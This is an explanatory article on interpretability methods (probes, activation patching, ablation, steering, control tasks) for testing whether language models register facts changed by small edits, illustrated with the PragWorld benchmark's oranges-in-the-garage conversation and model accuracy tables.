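# Probing language models for state changes after small edits to the context

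## What does it mean for a language model to register a changed fact?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It does this by computing long lists of numbers, called hidden activations. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify properties of a text from numbers like these. They use probes to test whether a model keeps track of the situation in the text, such as who is where, what is in which box, or who believes what. A sharp test is to edit a word or two so that a fact about the situation changes, then check whether the activations and the model's answers change with it. Such tests need access to the model's activations, so most use open models, which anyone can download, with up to about 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Many of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results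 do not measure today's strongest systems.

### Oranges in the garage

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark by making small edits to short conversations. In one example, A asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and B replies "he didn't". The edited version changes only B's reply, to "he did".

Now take the proposition "there are oranges in the garage". After the edit it is true, assuming nobody has moved the oranges since. Before the edit, the conversation doesn't quite establish that it is false. In the longer version, which comes from an older dataset, A first asks B whether B left the oranges in the garage, and B replies "I left the watermelons there." *GRICE*, the paper by Zheng, Qiu and colleagues that the conversation comes from, treats replies of this sort as an indirect "no", where the speaker affirms something close to a "yes" and the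 listener infers the "no". So B didn't leave oranges in the garage, and neither did Noah, but Emma, who also comes up in the conversation, might have.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, borrow a definition of state from linguistics. At any point, the text so far is consistent with a set of possible situations. A proposition is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. These truth values make up the state. Each new sentence updates the set, which can change the truth values of propositions about things the sentence doesn't mention. In their example, a chest contains a key and the player picks up the key. The chest is now empty, although the sentence about picking up the key doesn't mention the chest.

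By this standard, the edit changes "Noah left oranges in the garage" from false to true, but it changes "there are oranges in the garage" only from unknown to true. The question about Noah is the cleaner test because PragWorld accepts only "yes" or "no". From the original conversation, a model can only guess whether there are oranges in the garage, and "no" is a reasonable guess. A probe with two labels would likewise have to label the unknown case "false".

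In the full conversation, A asks "Did Noah leave them there?", and "them" could conceivably mean the watermelons. Vashistha and colleagues remove this ambiguity in the short example by replacing "them" with "oranges", but a model given the full conversation has to work out what "them" refers to before it can infer anything about the oranges from the edit.

### What happens between the text and the answer

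The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ("Didn't" usually makes two or more tokens and "did" makes one, so even an edit this small can shift every later token by a position.) The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Most models that researchers test this way have a few dozen layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them.

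The residual stream is the running vector at a token's position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these vectors as parallel streams, one for each token position, which every layer reads from and writes back to. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer writes can still be present at a later one. "Hidden activations" is the general name for the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer.

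Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to other tokens and brings in a weighted mix of what their streams hold. The other main part of a layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. For a yes/no question, an experimenter can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

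In standard models of this kind a head reads only the current position and the ones before it, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. This has a useful consequence for the oranges. Up to the edited word, the two runs are identical. The activations at "oranges" and "garage" in A's question can't carry any trace of B's reply, since the reply comes later. Any difference starts at "did" or "didn't", and attention has to carry it forward to the place where the model answers. A probe for the changed fact therefore has to look at the edited word or somewhere after it. (The models that Li and colleagues studied, BART and T5, are an exception: they have encoders that read in both directions, so an early word can take in a later one.)

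Researchers have four main ways of examining these activations. The first, a linear probe, reads them without changing them. It is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of hidden activations. For the oranges, researchers would run the model on many conversations in which somebody did or didn't leave an object somewhere, and record the activations at a later token. They would then train the probe to tell the two groups apart and apply it to both versions of the conversation about Noah. If the probe classifies both versions correctly, the fact is decodable, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

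Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Vashistha and colleagues copy the residual stream at one layer of the edited run into the original run and measure how much more probable the edited version's correct answer becomes. If the patch turns "no" into "yes", the copied activations contained something that affects the answer.

Ablation removes or zeroes a part of the model, or a direction in its activations, to see what depends on it. PragWorld zeroes the MLP of one layer at a time and calls the layer useful if accuracy falls and harmful if accuracy rises. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

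Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the output. The vector is often the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, here those with the oranges in the garage and those without. If adding it to the original run makes the model answer "yes", that direction can influence the answer. However, Barez and colleagues warn that steering may work through pathways that have little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour.

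### True in the text, true in the world, and what the model will say

Noah is fictional, so whether he left the oranges depends only on the described situation. Zheng and colleagues generated their conversations from a simulated world, which a program fills at random with objects, places and people. A model therefore can't work out where the oranges are from what it learned in training, which makes the example a good test of whether the model follows the text.

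If a story puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is true in the story and false in the world, and a model may well hold information about both. Information the model learned in training is called parametric knowledge, as distinct from information in the current context. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that following a false context is acceptable when the task is to stay faithful to the context, but not when the task is to be factually correct. PragWorld contains a mild case of the same conflict, in which one edit turns an ordinary birthday cake into one that changes colour every time someone claps. The edited conversation contains such a cake, even though everything else the model has read about cakes makes it unlikely.

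The model's answer can differ from the truth in the text because the model favours one answer, as several of the small models in PragWorld strongly do, or because the user has instructed it to answer falsely. In a probing experiment, it is easy to mistake one for the other. Suppose the model answers every question in the probe's training set correctly, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the proposition is true. Then "Noah left oranges in the garage" and "the model is about to answer yes" have the same label on every example, and the probe may have learned to read either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that fitting a probe on examples where the model answers as prescribed cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. More examples of this kind don't help. The set needs examples where the two labels differ, for instance because the model gets some answers wrong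 or because some questions ask whether Noah *failed* to leave the oranges.

### Two kinds of edit

An answer-changing edit is a small change to the context that alters the correct answer to a question, while an answer-preserving edit leaves the correct answer the same. The same edit can be either, depending on the question. Replacing "didn't" with "did" changes the answer to "Did Noah leave oranges in the garage?" but doesn't affect whether B left watermelons there. Another PragWorld edit raises the number of strawberries in the backyard from two to three, which preserves the answer to "Are there some strawberries in the backyard?" but changes the answer to "Are there exactly two?"

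Deciding which kind an edit is occasionally requires a judgement about language. Vashistha and colleagues change "all grapefruits are in the playroom" to "some grapefruits are in the playroom". Logically, the second statement follows from the first and leaves open whether all the grapefruits are there. But people normally take "some" to mean "not all", and the benchmark uses that reading.

After an answer-changing edit, a good model gives the new answer. A probe should also be able to read the new value of the fact in question from the model's activations, while its readings for facts the edit doesn't touch should stay the same. After an answer-preserving edit, both the answer and the probe's reading of the fact in question should stay the same.

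Editing the context will change the model's activations as a whole. Vashistha and colleagues think it likely that, with activation vectors this large, any two distinct texts get distinct encodings. A difference between the activations after "he did" and "he didn't" is therefore very weak evidence that the model has registered the changed fact, since the activations after "he didn't" and "he did not" would also differ. A reasonable minimum standard is that a probe can decode the new truth value from the activations, and that its output doesn't switch when the wording changes but the fact stays the same. A stricter standard also requires that the model use this information when it answers, which only interventions such as patching can test.

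A test needs both kinds of edit because a bad model can do well on either kind alone. A model that switches its answer whenever a "not" appears or disappears will do well on edits like the one about Noah. One that answers "no" to everything will pass every answer-preserving edit whose correct answer is "no". Neither model would do well on robust accuracy, PragWorld's strictest measure, which is the share of items on which a model answers the original and all its edited versions correctly.

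### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the probe and the model are both right about the original conversation, and then an edit changes "didn't" to "did". The probe's reading and the model's answer may each change to match the edit, or may not.

| | The answer changes to "yes" | The answer stays "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **The probe reads the new state** | The model has probably registered the change. Whether the answer depends on what the probe reads is still open. | The new state is available, but the model fails to use it or something overrides it. Or the probe works the state out for itself. |
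| **The probe reads the old state** | The model holds the new state in a form or place that the probe misses, or it answers by a shortcut. | The model has probably missed the change. Or it holds the new state where the probe can't read it and doesn't use it. |

In the top-left case, the probe and the answer are both right. This is the hoped-for result, but it does not establish that the model uses the information the probe reads, because the model could answer from one set of activations while the probe reads another. The natural next step is to test this with patching.

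The top right case has attracted the most interest, since it suggests a model that has the correct state but answers wrongly. Something like this happens in arithmetic. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained to predict the first digit of a correct sum could recover it even when the model went on to give a wrong result. The probes reached high accuracy only in the deeper layers, which suggests they weren't doing the addition themselves, since they should then have succeeded wherever the two numbers to be added were decodable. The same worry applies to the oranges, because a probe that reads activations right after "he did" may be detecting only the word "did" and not where the oranges are.

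A probe and a model's answer can also disagree in different ways. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) distinguishes cases where the model answers wrongly and the probe has low confidence from cases where both are confident but disagree. It also raises the possibility that probes work better on some questions and direct questioning works better on others. Only confident disagreement looks much like a model contradicting what it internally represents as true, so counting all disagreements would overstate how often that happens.

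In the bottom left, the model answers correctly but the probe misses the change. The model may have taken a shortcut, since the word "did" sits close to the question and a model could go from "did" to "yes" without representing the garage at all. But the fault may also lie with the probe, because a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can separate at the chosen layer and token. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that "the property is not encoded". *Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. I think the two positions are compatible, because a single failed probe shows little and the evidence grows stronger as more probes of different types fail across layers and tokens. The same caution applies to the bottom right, where a missed change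 is the simplest explanation but not the only one.

The outputs show only which column of this table a case falls in. A "yes" after the edit could come from a model that has updated its representation of the garage or from one that matched a word. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with identical inputs and outputs can run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. A "no" is just as ambiguous. The model may never have taken in B's reply, or it may have taken it in and lost it before answering, and these faults need different repairs.

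## How can a probe be tested for reading the updated fact?

A probe can give the right reading for the oranges without detecting anything about the garage. It may have learned that "did" usually goes with "yes", or that facts in a story mostly stay the same. A high accuracy score doesn't rule this out. To do that, the test's designers must carefully choose the pairs of texts, how to count successes, and the simpler predictors that the probe has to beat.

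### Building pairs and choosing where to read

The test starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the edit, so that a fact is true in one version and false in the other. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses such pairs for facts about the world, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one version's activations from the other's cancels most of what the two share, such as their topic and sentence structure.

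Vicidomini swaps a content word instead of adding "not", because negation adds tokens and shifts the activations along a direction of its own, whether or not the statement is true. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a truth direction fitted on affirmative statements ranked new affirmative statements almost perfectly and negated ones almost exactly backwards. The edit from "he didn't" to "he did" has the same problem because it removes a negation. Vashistha and colleagues also have an edit that avoids this, which replaces "watermelons" with "oranges" in B's first reply. A good test set would contain both kinds of edit, and would include edits that make a fact false as well as edits that make one true. If every edit makes a fact true, the probe can learn to recognise edited texts instead of reading the fact.

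The experimenter then runs the model on every text and records the activations at one token. This token has to come after the edit and should be the same in both versions. Vicidomini records them at the full stop. Without the full stop, the last token would be "star" or "planet", and the probe could use the word itself. The effect is measurable at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet computed anything. The AUC there, which is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, was 0.5 (chance level) with the full stop and averaged 0.534 over six models without it.

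Patching can help to choose which token and layer to probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) asked models to label statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then copied in activations from a run with "Toronto", one position and layer at a time. In LLaMA-2-13B, copying made the answer "TRUE" more likely at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token before the answer. The activations over the name probably encode only which city it is, and those at the last token already encode the answer. The end of the statement is therefore the best place to look for its truth, and the paper's probes read there. For the oranges, the equivalent place is the punctuation after B's last reply.

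### Fitting the probe

Write $h$ for the vector of activations at the chosen token and layer, and give each text a label $y$, which is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability that the fact is true:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ sets the threshold. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

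$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters when $h$ has thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred training pairs.

The difference-of-means direction needs no search. It runs from the average activation for false facts, $\mu^-$, to the average for true ones, $\mu^+$:

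$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Once the data are centred, the probe classifies a fact as true if $\theta^\top h$ is positive. With matched pairs, $\theta$ is the average of the differences within pairs.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions, as *The Geometry of Truth* explains. Suppose the activations also vary with another feature, for example the formality of the text, whose direction overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression will classify well by tilting $w$ away from the truth direction to avoid interference from formality. The difference of means, $\theta$, still points along the truth direction if formality is balanced between the two groups, but the interference can make it classify less well. For new data of the same kind, *The Geometry of Truth* therefore uses $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance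 of the activations around their own group's average. This changes the decision boundary and leaves $\theta$ available as a direction for steering.

### Holding data back

Since each layer gives a different probe, researchers divide the pairs into three sets. They fit the probes on the training set, choose the layer on the validation set and report accuracy on a held-out test set. Both versions of a text have to go into the same set, or the training set will include topics from the test set.

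Choosing the best layer on the data used for the final score inflates that score. To measure the inflation, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within pairs and repeated the whole procedure 200 times, including the search over 29 layers. With 45 pairs and shuffled labels, the best layer had an average AUC of 0.588, whereas an unbiased score would average 0.5. The real labels gave 0.938, higher than any of the shuffled runs.

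The test set should also contain sentence templates, names and objects that the probe has never seen, because accuracy can fall sharply on them. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, trained probes to read a digit that appears in a maths question. The probes were right 96 to 100% of the time on prompts that differed only in their numbers, such as bare additions. On word problems with unseen templates, probes reading at the last token of the prompt were right 12 to 27% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, found a similar fall with small invented mazes. Some of the auxiliary probes were right on 80 to 93% of the training items but only 24 to 31% of items from new families of mazes.

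### Scoring the change

A small edit leaves most facts in a text unchanged, so a probe can do well on average while ignoring edits. In an invented example, researchers write 100 pairs of short stories with ten objects in each story, and a probe reads whether each object is in the kitchen, giving 2,000 readings. Nothing moves in the original stories, while one object moves into or out of the kitchen in each edited story. Probe A mostly reports where an object started, while Probe B tracks the moves but makes more random errors.

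| Invented example | Readings | Probe A right | Probe B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects, original stories | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Objects that stay put, edited stories | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| The object that moves, edited stories | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| **All readings** | **2,000** | **1,920 (96%)** | **1,800 (90%)** |
| **Pairs with both readings of the moved object right** | **100 pairs** | **20 (20%)** | **82 (82%)** |

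Probe A leads by six points in average accuracy, although it misses four out of five changes. Counting only the edited stories barely helps, since A still gets 92% of those readings right. The last row scores each pair only on the fact that changed, and it ranks the probes correctly.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models texts about objects in seven boxes, with sentences describing objects being put in, taken out or moved. One set of probes read CodeLlama-13B's activations at the box number in each such sentence to predict what that box now held. The probes were 88% accurate, even counting only objects that the text mentions. But they found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of their "in the box" readings were correct. Most mentioned objects are in some other box, so "not in the box" is usually the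 correct answer.

Another advantage of scoring by pairs, which Sion states as a proposition, is that a decoder using only information the edit leaves unchanged can't get both versions right. It must give the same output for both, but the correct outputs differ. So a probe that relies on the opening description, or on the presence of the word "oranges", gets no pairs right, however high its average accuracy.

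For a fact with two possible values, a probe that always gives the two versions of a text opposite readings, but assigns them at random, gets both right half the time. A chance level of 25% for the pair is therefore too low, because it assumes the two readings are independent. Sion dropped a 25% threshold after simulations showed this, and instead compared accuracy on single texts with 50%.

One can also ask how far the reading moves. For a linear probe, the movement is

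$$\Delta = w^\top (h_{\text{edited}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

$\Delta$ does not depend on the threshold $b$. It should be positive when the edit makes the fact true, negative when it makes it false, and close to zero when it leaves the fact alone. This measure is more lenient than a fixed threshold. If an edit makes the fact true and the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.70, $\Delta$ has the right sign even though the probe classifies the fact as true both times. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) scores its probes both with a fixed threshold and by comparison within a pair, and reporting both seems right for state changes too. If $\Delta$ has the right sign but the fixed threshold gives poor results, the activations probably carry the change and the threshold is wrong for these texts.

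### Simpler explanations and how to test them

The simplest alternative explanation for a probe's success is that it reads the initial state instead of the updated one. Li and colleagues tested this with a baseline that predicts no change. One of their datasets describes beakers of coloured liquid and a series of instructions to pour, mix or drain them. Their probe on T5 got the complete final contents right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for the no-change baseline and 64.9% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The probe should therefore be judged by its margin of 11 to 13 points over these figures. In their other dataset, a text adventure game, the T5 probe was right for 96.9% of objects, compared with 81.8% for always predicting the most common final state.

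A probe for "the apple is in Box 1" may also respond to any mention of an apple. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes to detect whether the text mentions an object anywhere. If a mention probe succeeds where a location probe fails, the activations encode the object's name but not its location. If both succeed, the location probe should still tell two boxes apart when two versions of the text mention the same objects.

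Recency is harder to exclude, because the last box named with an object is usually the right one. If the apple starts in Box 0 and the text then moves it to Box 1, the last box named with the apple is Box 1, which is correct. A short program that always picks the last box named with the object makes a good baseline. This rule fails on removals. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the last box named with the jar is Box 2, but the jar is no longer there. If the probe does well on moves and badly on removals, it is probably following recency.

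Other shortcuts depend on vocabulary, and experimenters may not think of them in advance. Classifiers that use only the text, not the model's activations, catch many of these. The usual one is TF-IDF with logistic regression, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to rarer ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both this classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

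These baselines can be strong. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probed for which of six kinds of thinking a question demands. The probes reached 90% and a baseline using word counts reached 73%, where chance is about 17%. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect flattering or overly agreeable responses. On Gemma-3-12B, the text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probe, a gap too small to show much about the activations. In Sion's main test, the probe did worse than the baseline. It had to identify a point on the path that the model had not chosen, and it got 2% of pairs right, while a classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

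Word counts do worse when meaning depends on how words combine. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.83 for a text classifier and 0.97 for probes in detecting sentiment, where word counts are unreliable for phrases such as "not bad". In the oranges example, the text classifier would do far too well, since "did" means yes and "didn't" means no. One remedy is to vary the question too, asking "Did Noah leave oranges in the garage?" in half the conversations and "Did Noah forget to leave oranges in the garage?" in the other half. Then "he did" means the oranges are in the garage in only half the cases.

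### Control tasks

The baselines so far test what the data give away. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it fixed. The model has no reason to encode these random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

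$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could memorise almost any labelling.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks poorly resemble real language, because the best possible solution to one is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the activations come from a model with random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Barez and colleagues still recommend selectivity in their 2026 review.

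Control tasks are difficult to apply to state changes. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. If whole conversations were given random labels, even a very powerful probe would score at chance on new conversations. Random labels for names or objects make more sense, because they test whether the probe has memorised that Noah tends to leave things in garages. As another substitute, Li and colleagues read the state of one entity from the tokens of a different one. With the beakers, reading from the wrong beaker's description did barely better than guessing the most common final state. In the adventure game, reading from the wrong object lowered the score by only one to three points, so the tokens of one object must carry much information about the others or about the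 game as a whole.

### A perfect score from the wrong cause

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that a probe can be badly misleading. They gave 750 problems of three types to Qwen3-14B: deductive problems that apply rules, inductive ones that generalise from patterns, and abductive ones that look for the best explanation. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy on held-out problems, and the activations formed three cleanly separated clusters when plotted.

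But each type came from a different benchmark, with its own style and vocabulary. The abductive problems also had two answer options, while the others had four. A probe trained to name the benchmark also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels were the same. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

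They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but the regression alone can't show that. The benchmark determines the label, so removing every linear trace of the benchmark would reduce a linear probe to about chance accuracy even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment does show that 100% accuracy on these data is not evidence for such a representation. Their steering test adds some support for the stronger conclusion, since pushing activations from one type's average towards another's had no more effect than pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286).

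A probe can pass a test of state changes without reading the updated fact. If every edited story has an extra sentence in which somebody moves an object, the probe can predict the label from the story's length. To prevent this, the original story needs an added sentence of the same length in which somebody moves a different object.

### Why a strong enough probe always succeeds

There is also a mathematical reason for caution about powerful probes. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that standard language models almost certainly have this property. Let $r(s)$ be the final vector at the last token of a prompt $s$. For a model that starts from random parameters and trains by ordinary gradient descent, with probability one,

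$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s')$$

The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's parameters. Because of how these models are built, this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent can't move the parameters onto the set where the distance is zero. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions, and they recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, using the vectors at every position.

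Every fact about the prompt can therefore be computed from the vector. If $g(s)$ indicates whether the oranges are in the garage, then $g(r^{-1}(h))$ gives the same answer from the activations. A sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the prompt, compute where the oranges are, and be perfectly accurate even if the model had not inferred their location. Hewitt and Liang had already warned of this for any encoding that loses no information.

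Belinkov recounts that some researchers have argued for using the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That estimate is less interesting if the mapping from text to activations is injective, since the activations then hold all the information in the text. It is still worth testing whether the model has put the changed fact into a form that is easy to read, but this requires a probe with limited capacity.

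Using only linear probes helps somewhat, but they can still read traces of individual words. Merin found that every word or digit varied in the experiments left a trace at the last token of the prompt, including an irrelevant number and the name of a colour. If the answer depends only on whether the prompt says "did" or "didn't", a linear probe can predict it from the trace of that word without reading the updated fact.

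Varying the question helps here too. The question can use "leave" or "forget to leave", and the reply can use "did" or "didn't". The oranges are in the garage in two of the four combinations, "leave" with "did" and "forget" with "didn't". A weighted sum of separate traces of the two words can get at most three of the four right. Merin calls the best score obtainable from separate traces the copy ceiling. A probe that beats it shows that the model has combined the two words, but not that it has combined them into the right fact, because a generic mixture of two inputs can make many different combinations readable at once. At one position in Qwen2.5-7B, probes could read even random functions of a pair of digits with 99 to 100% accuracy.

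Limited probes also miss information that is present in a model's activations. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed in one digit, and subtracted the average activation of the ten from each copy's activation. A linear probe could then read the digit 79 to 88% of the time on average in three of the models, and over 90% in the fourth. An ordinary probe that saw one prompt at a time never got above 52%, even after 45,000 training questions. Researchers should therefore compare the original and edited versions directly before concluding from a failed probe that a model failed to register an edit.

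### From readable to used

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the fact can be decoded, not that the model uses it. Merin gives an example. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country that a given city is in, without writing the country's name. From layer 12 on, a probe could read the country at the last token of the prompt with 92 to 100% accuracy. But replacing the activations there with those from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer. At an earlier position, swapping only the part of the activations that encodes the country changed the answer far more often than swapping a random part of the same size. The model therefore used the country at the earlier position, and the information the probe read at the last token was apparently left over.

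Interventions can also distinguish between probes that classify equally well. *The Geometry of Truth* added probe directions to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary to test whether LLaMA-2-13B would then label them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. For probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. However, a difference-of-means direction trained only to separate likely from unlikely text scored 0.70. The true statements in this dataset are also the likely ones, so a large effect doesn't show whether a direction represents truth or how likely the text is.

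The most direct test for a changed state is to copy the activations that may encode it from one run into another. Li and colleagues used two texts that opened with the same description of some beakers, then drained the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They copied the activations for the second beaker's opening description from the second run into the first. The combined activations should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text described. After the copying, 75% of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 38% before. The copied activations were for the same words in both texts, so the procedure didn't simply swap one word for another.

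Patching the activations at "did" into the original conversation about Noah would not have that safeguard, because it carries over the word along with anything the model has inferred from it. Merin had the same problem in two-step arithmetic. Swapping the part of the activations that seemed to encode an intermediate result changed the final answer in 28 to 35% of pairs, but in only 1 to 3% once Merin first removed the directions that encode the copied digit. The higher figure had looked like proof that the model computed the intermediate result early and was using it.

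## How often do answers go wrong after a small edit?

A model's answers are much easier to check than its activations, so they are a good place to start. PragWorld, the source of the edited conversation about Noah and the oranges, has 2,614 short conversations, each with a yes/no question. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, correctly answers 73% of the questions in the hand-edited part. But it gets a conversation and all its edited versions right only 49% of the time.

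### How PragWorld is built

Vashistha and colleagues made the 500 items of the manual split by editing 44 conversations from GRICE and 33 from CICERO by hand. GRICE contains program-generated conversations about who left what in which room. CICERO is a 2022 dataset of everyday dialogues, in which a patient might describe a stomach ache or a traveller ask about flights to New York. One author wrote each item, another reviewed it, and they kept it only if both agreed.

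There were seven kinds of edit. The last column of the table below gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on the manual split for questions whose correct answer is "yes". The eight rows together contain only 277 such questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Edit | Example | GPT-3.5, "yes" questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60% |
| Negation | "he didn't" becomes "he did" | 52% |
| Substitution | "I left the watermelons there" becomes "I left the oranges there" | 51% |
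| Swap | A asks about watermelons and B mentions oranges, instead of the reverse | 38% |
| Quantity | "two are there" becomes "three are there" | 48% |
| Quantifier | "all grapefruits" becomes "some grapefruits" | 54% |
| Logical connective | "apples and oranges" becomes "apples or oranges" | 75% |
| Inconsistent detail | a birthday cake becomes one that changes colour when someone claps | 80% |

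The other 2,114 items form the synthetic split. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new conversations modelled on 104 existing ones, and simple programs applied five of the seven edits, all except negation and inconsistent details. The questions came from templates, such as "Did Lucas place six apples in the kitchen?", and the authors answered them by hand.

### From 73% to 49%

These are results for some of the models on the manual split:

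| Model | Originals | Edited versions | Robust accuracy | "Yes" questions | "No" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0% | 48.8% | 14.3% | 10.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3% | 64.2% | 22.4% | 93.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4% | 70.9% | 42.9% | 52.7% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6% | 74.1% | 49.0% | 66.1% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5% | 72.1% | 49.0% | 54.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.6% | 76.4% | 55.1% | 59.9% | 97.8% |
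| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 80.4% | 61.2% | 70.8% | 93.3% |

Models score only slightly lower on the edited versions than on the originals. The difference is about two points for Llama-3.1-8B and half a point for GPT-3.5. Only robust accuracy drops by a large amount, and any imperfect model will score lower on that measure because it requires several correct answers at once.

How much lower depends on the size of the groups. Vashistha and colleagues don't give the number of groups, but their percentages imply it. Llama-3.1-8B's 74.49% on originals is 73 out of 98, its 72.14% on edited versions is 290 out of 402, and 98 and 402 add up to the 500 items. So there are 98 groups, with an average of about four edited versions each. If Llama's errors were independent of each other, it would get a typical group fully right with probability

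$$0.745 \times 0.721^4 \approx 0.20$$

Llama actually got 48 of the 98 groups fully right, or 49%. Uneven group sizes would raise the expected figure, because small groups are easier to get fully right, but probably not to 49%. Even if half the groups had one edited version and the other half had seven, independent errors would give only about 31%. The errors must therefore cluster. All 137 of Llama's wrong answers are in 50 groups, nearly three per group.

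In 25 of those 50 groups, Llama got the original wrong, so the edits can't explain all 50 failures. In the other 25, it got the original right and at least one edited version wrong. Those 25 are about a third of the 73 groups where it got the original right. That share is probably the most useful figure here for judging how easily an edit makes Llama go wrong. Robust accuracy counts both kinds of failure together. It also falls as a benchmark adds more edits per conversation, so it can only be used to compare models tested on the same groups.

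### A preference for "no"

Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 95% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 55% of those whose answer was "yes". Some smaller models were far more biased toward one answer. Llama-3.2-3B answered "no" to about 90% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B was strongly biased toward "yes".

This bias explains part of the clustering. If each group had five versions with the same correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B would get all five right 76% of the time when the answer was "no", but only 5% of the time when it was "yes". With the benchmark's mix of 223 "no" and 277 "yes" questions, it would get all five right in about 37% of groups, even if its errors were otherwise independent. Real groups also contain edits that change the answer, which would lower this figure. So the bias probably doesn't explain all of the clustering, and some conversations may be harder than others.

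The bias also makes the scores on answer-changing edits hard to interpret. Vashistha and colleagues report "flip accuracy", the share of these edited versions that the model answers correctly, whether or not its answer flipped. Llama-3.2-3B got 63% while answering "no" almost every time, which makes Llama-3.1-8B's 75% less impressive.

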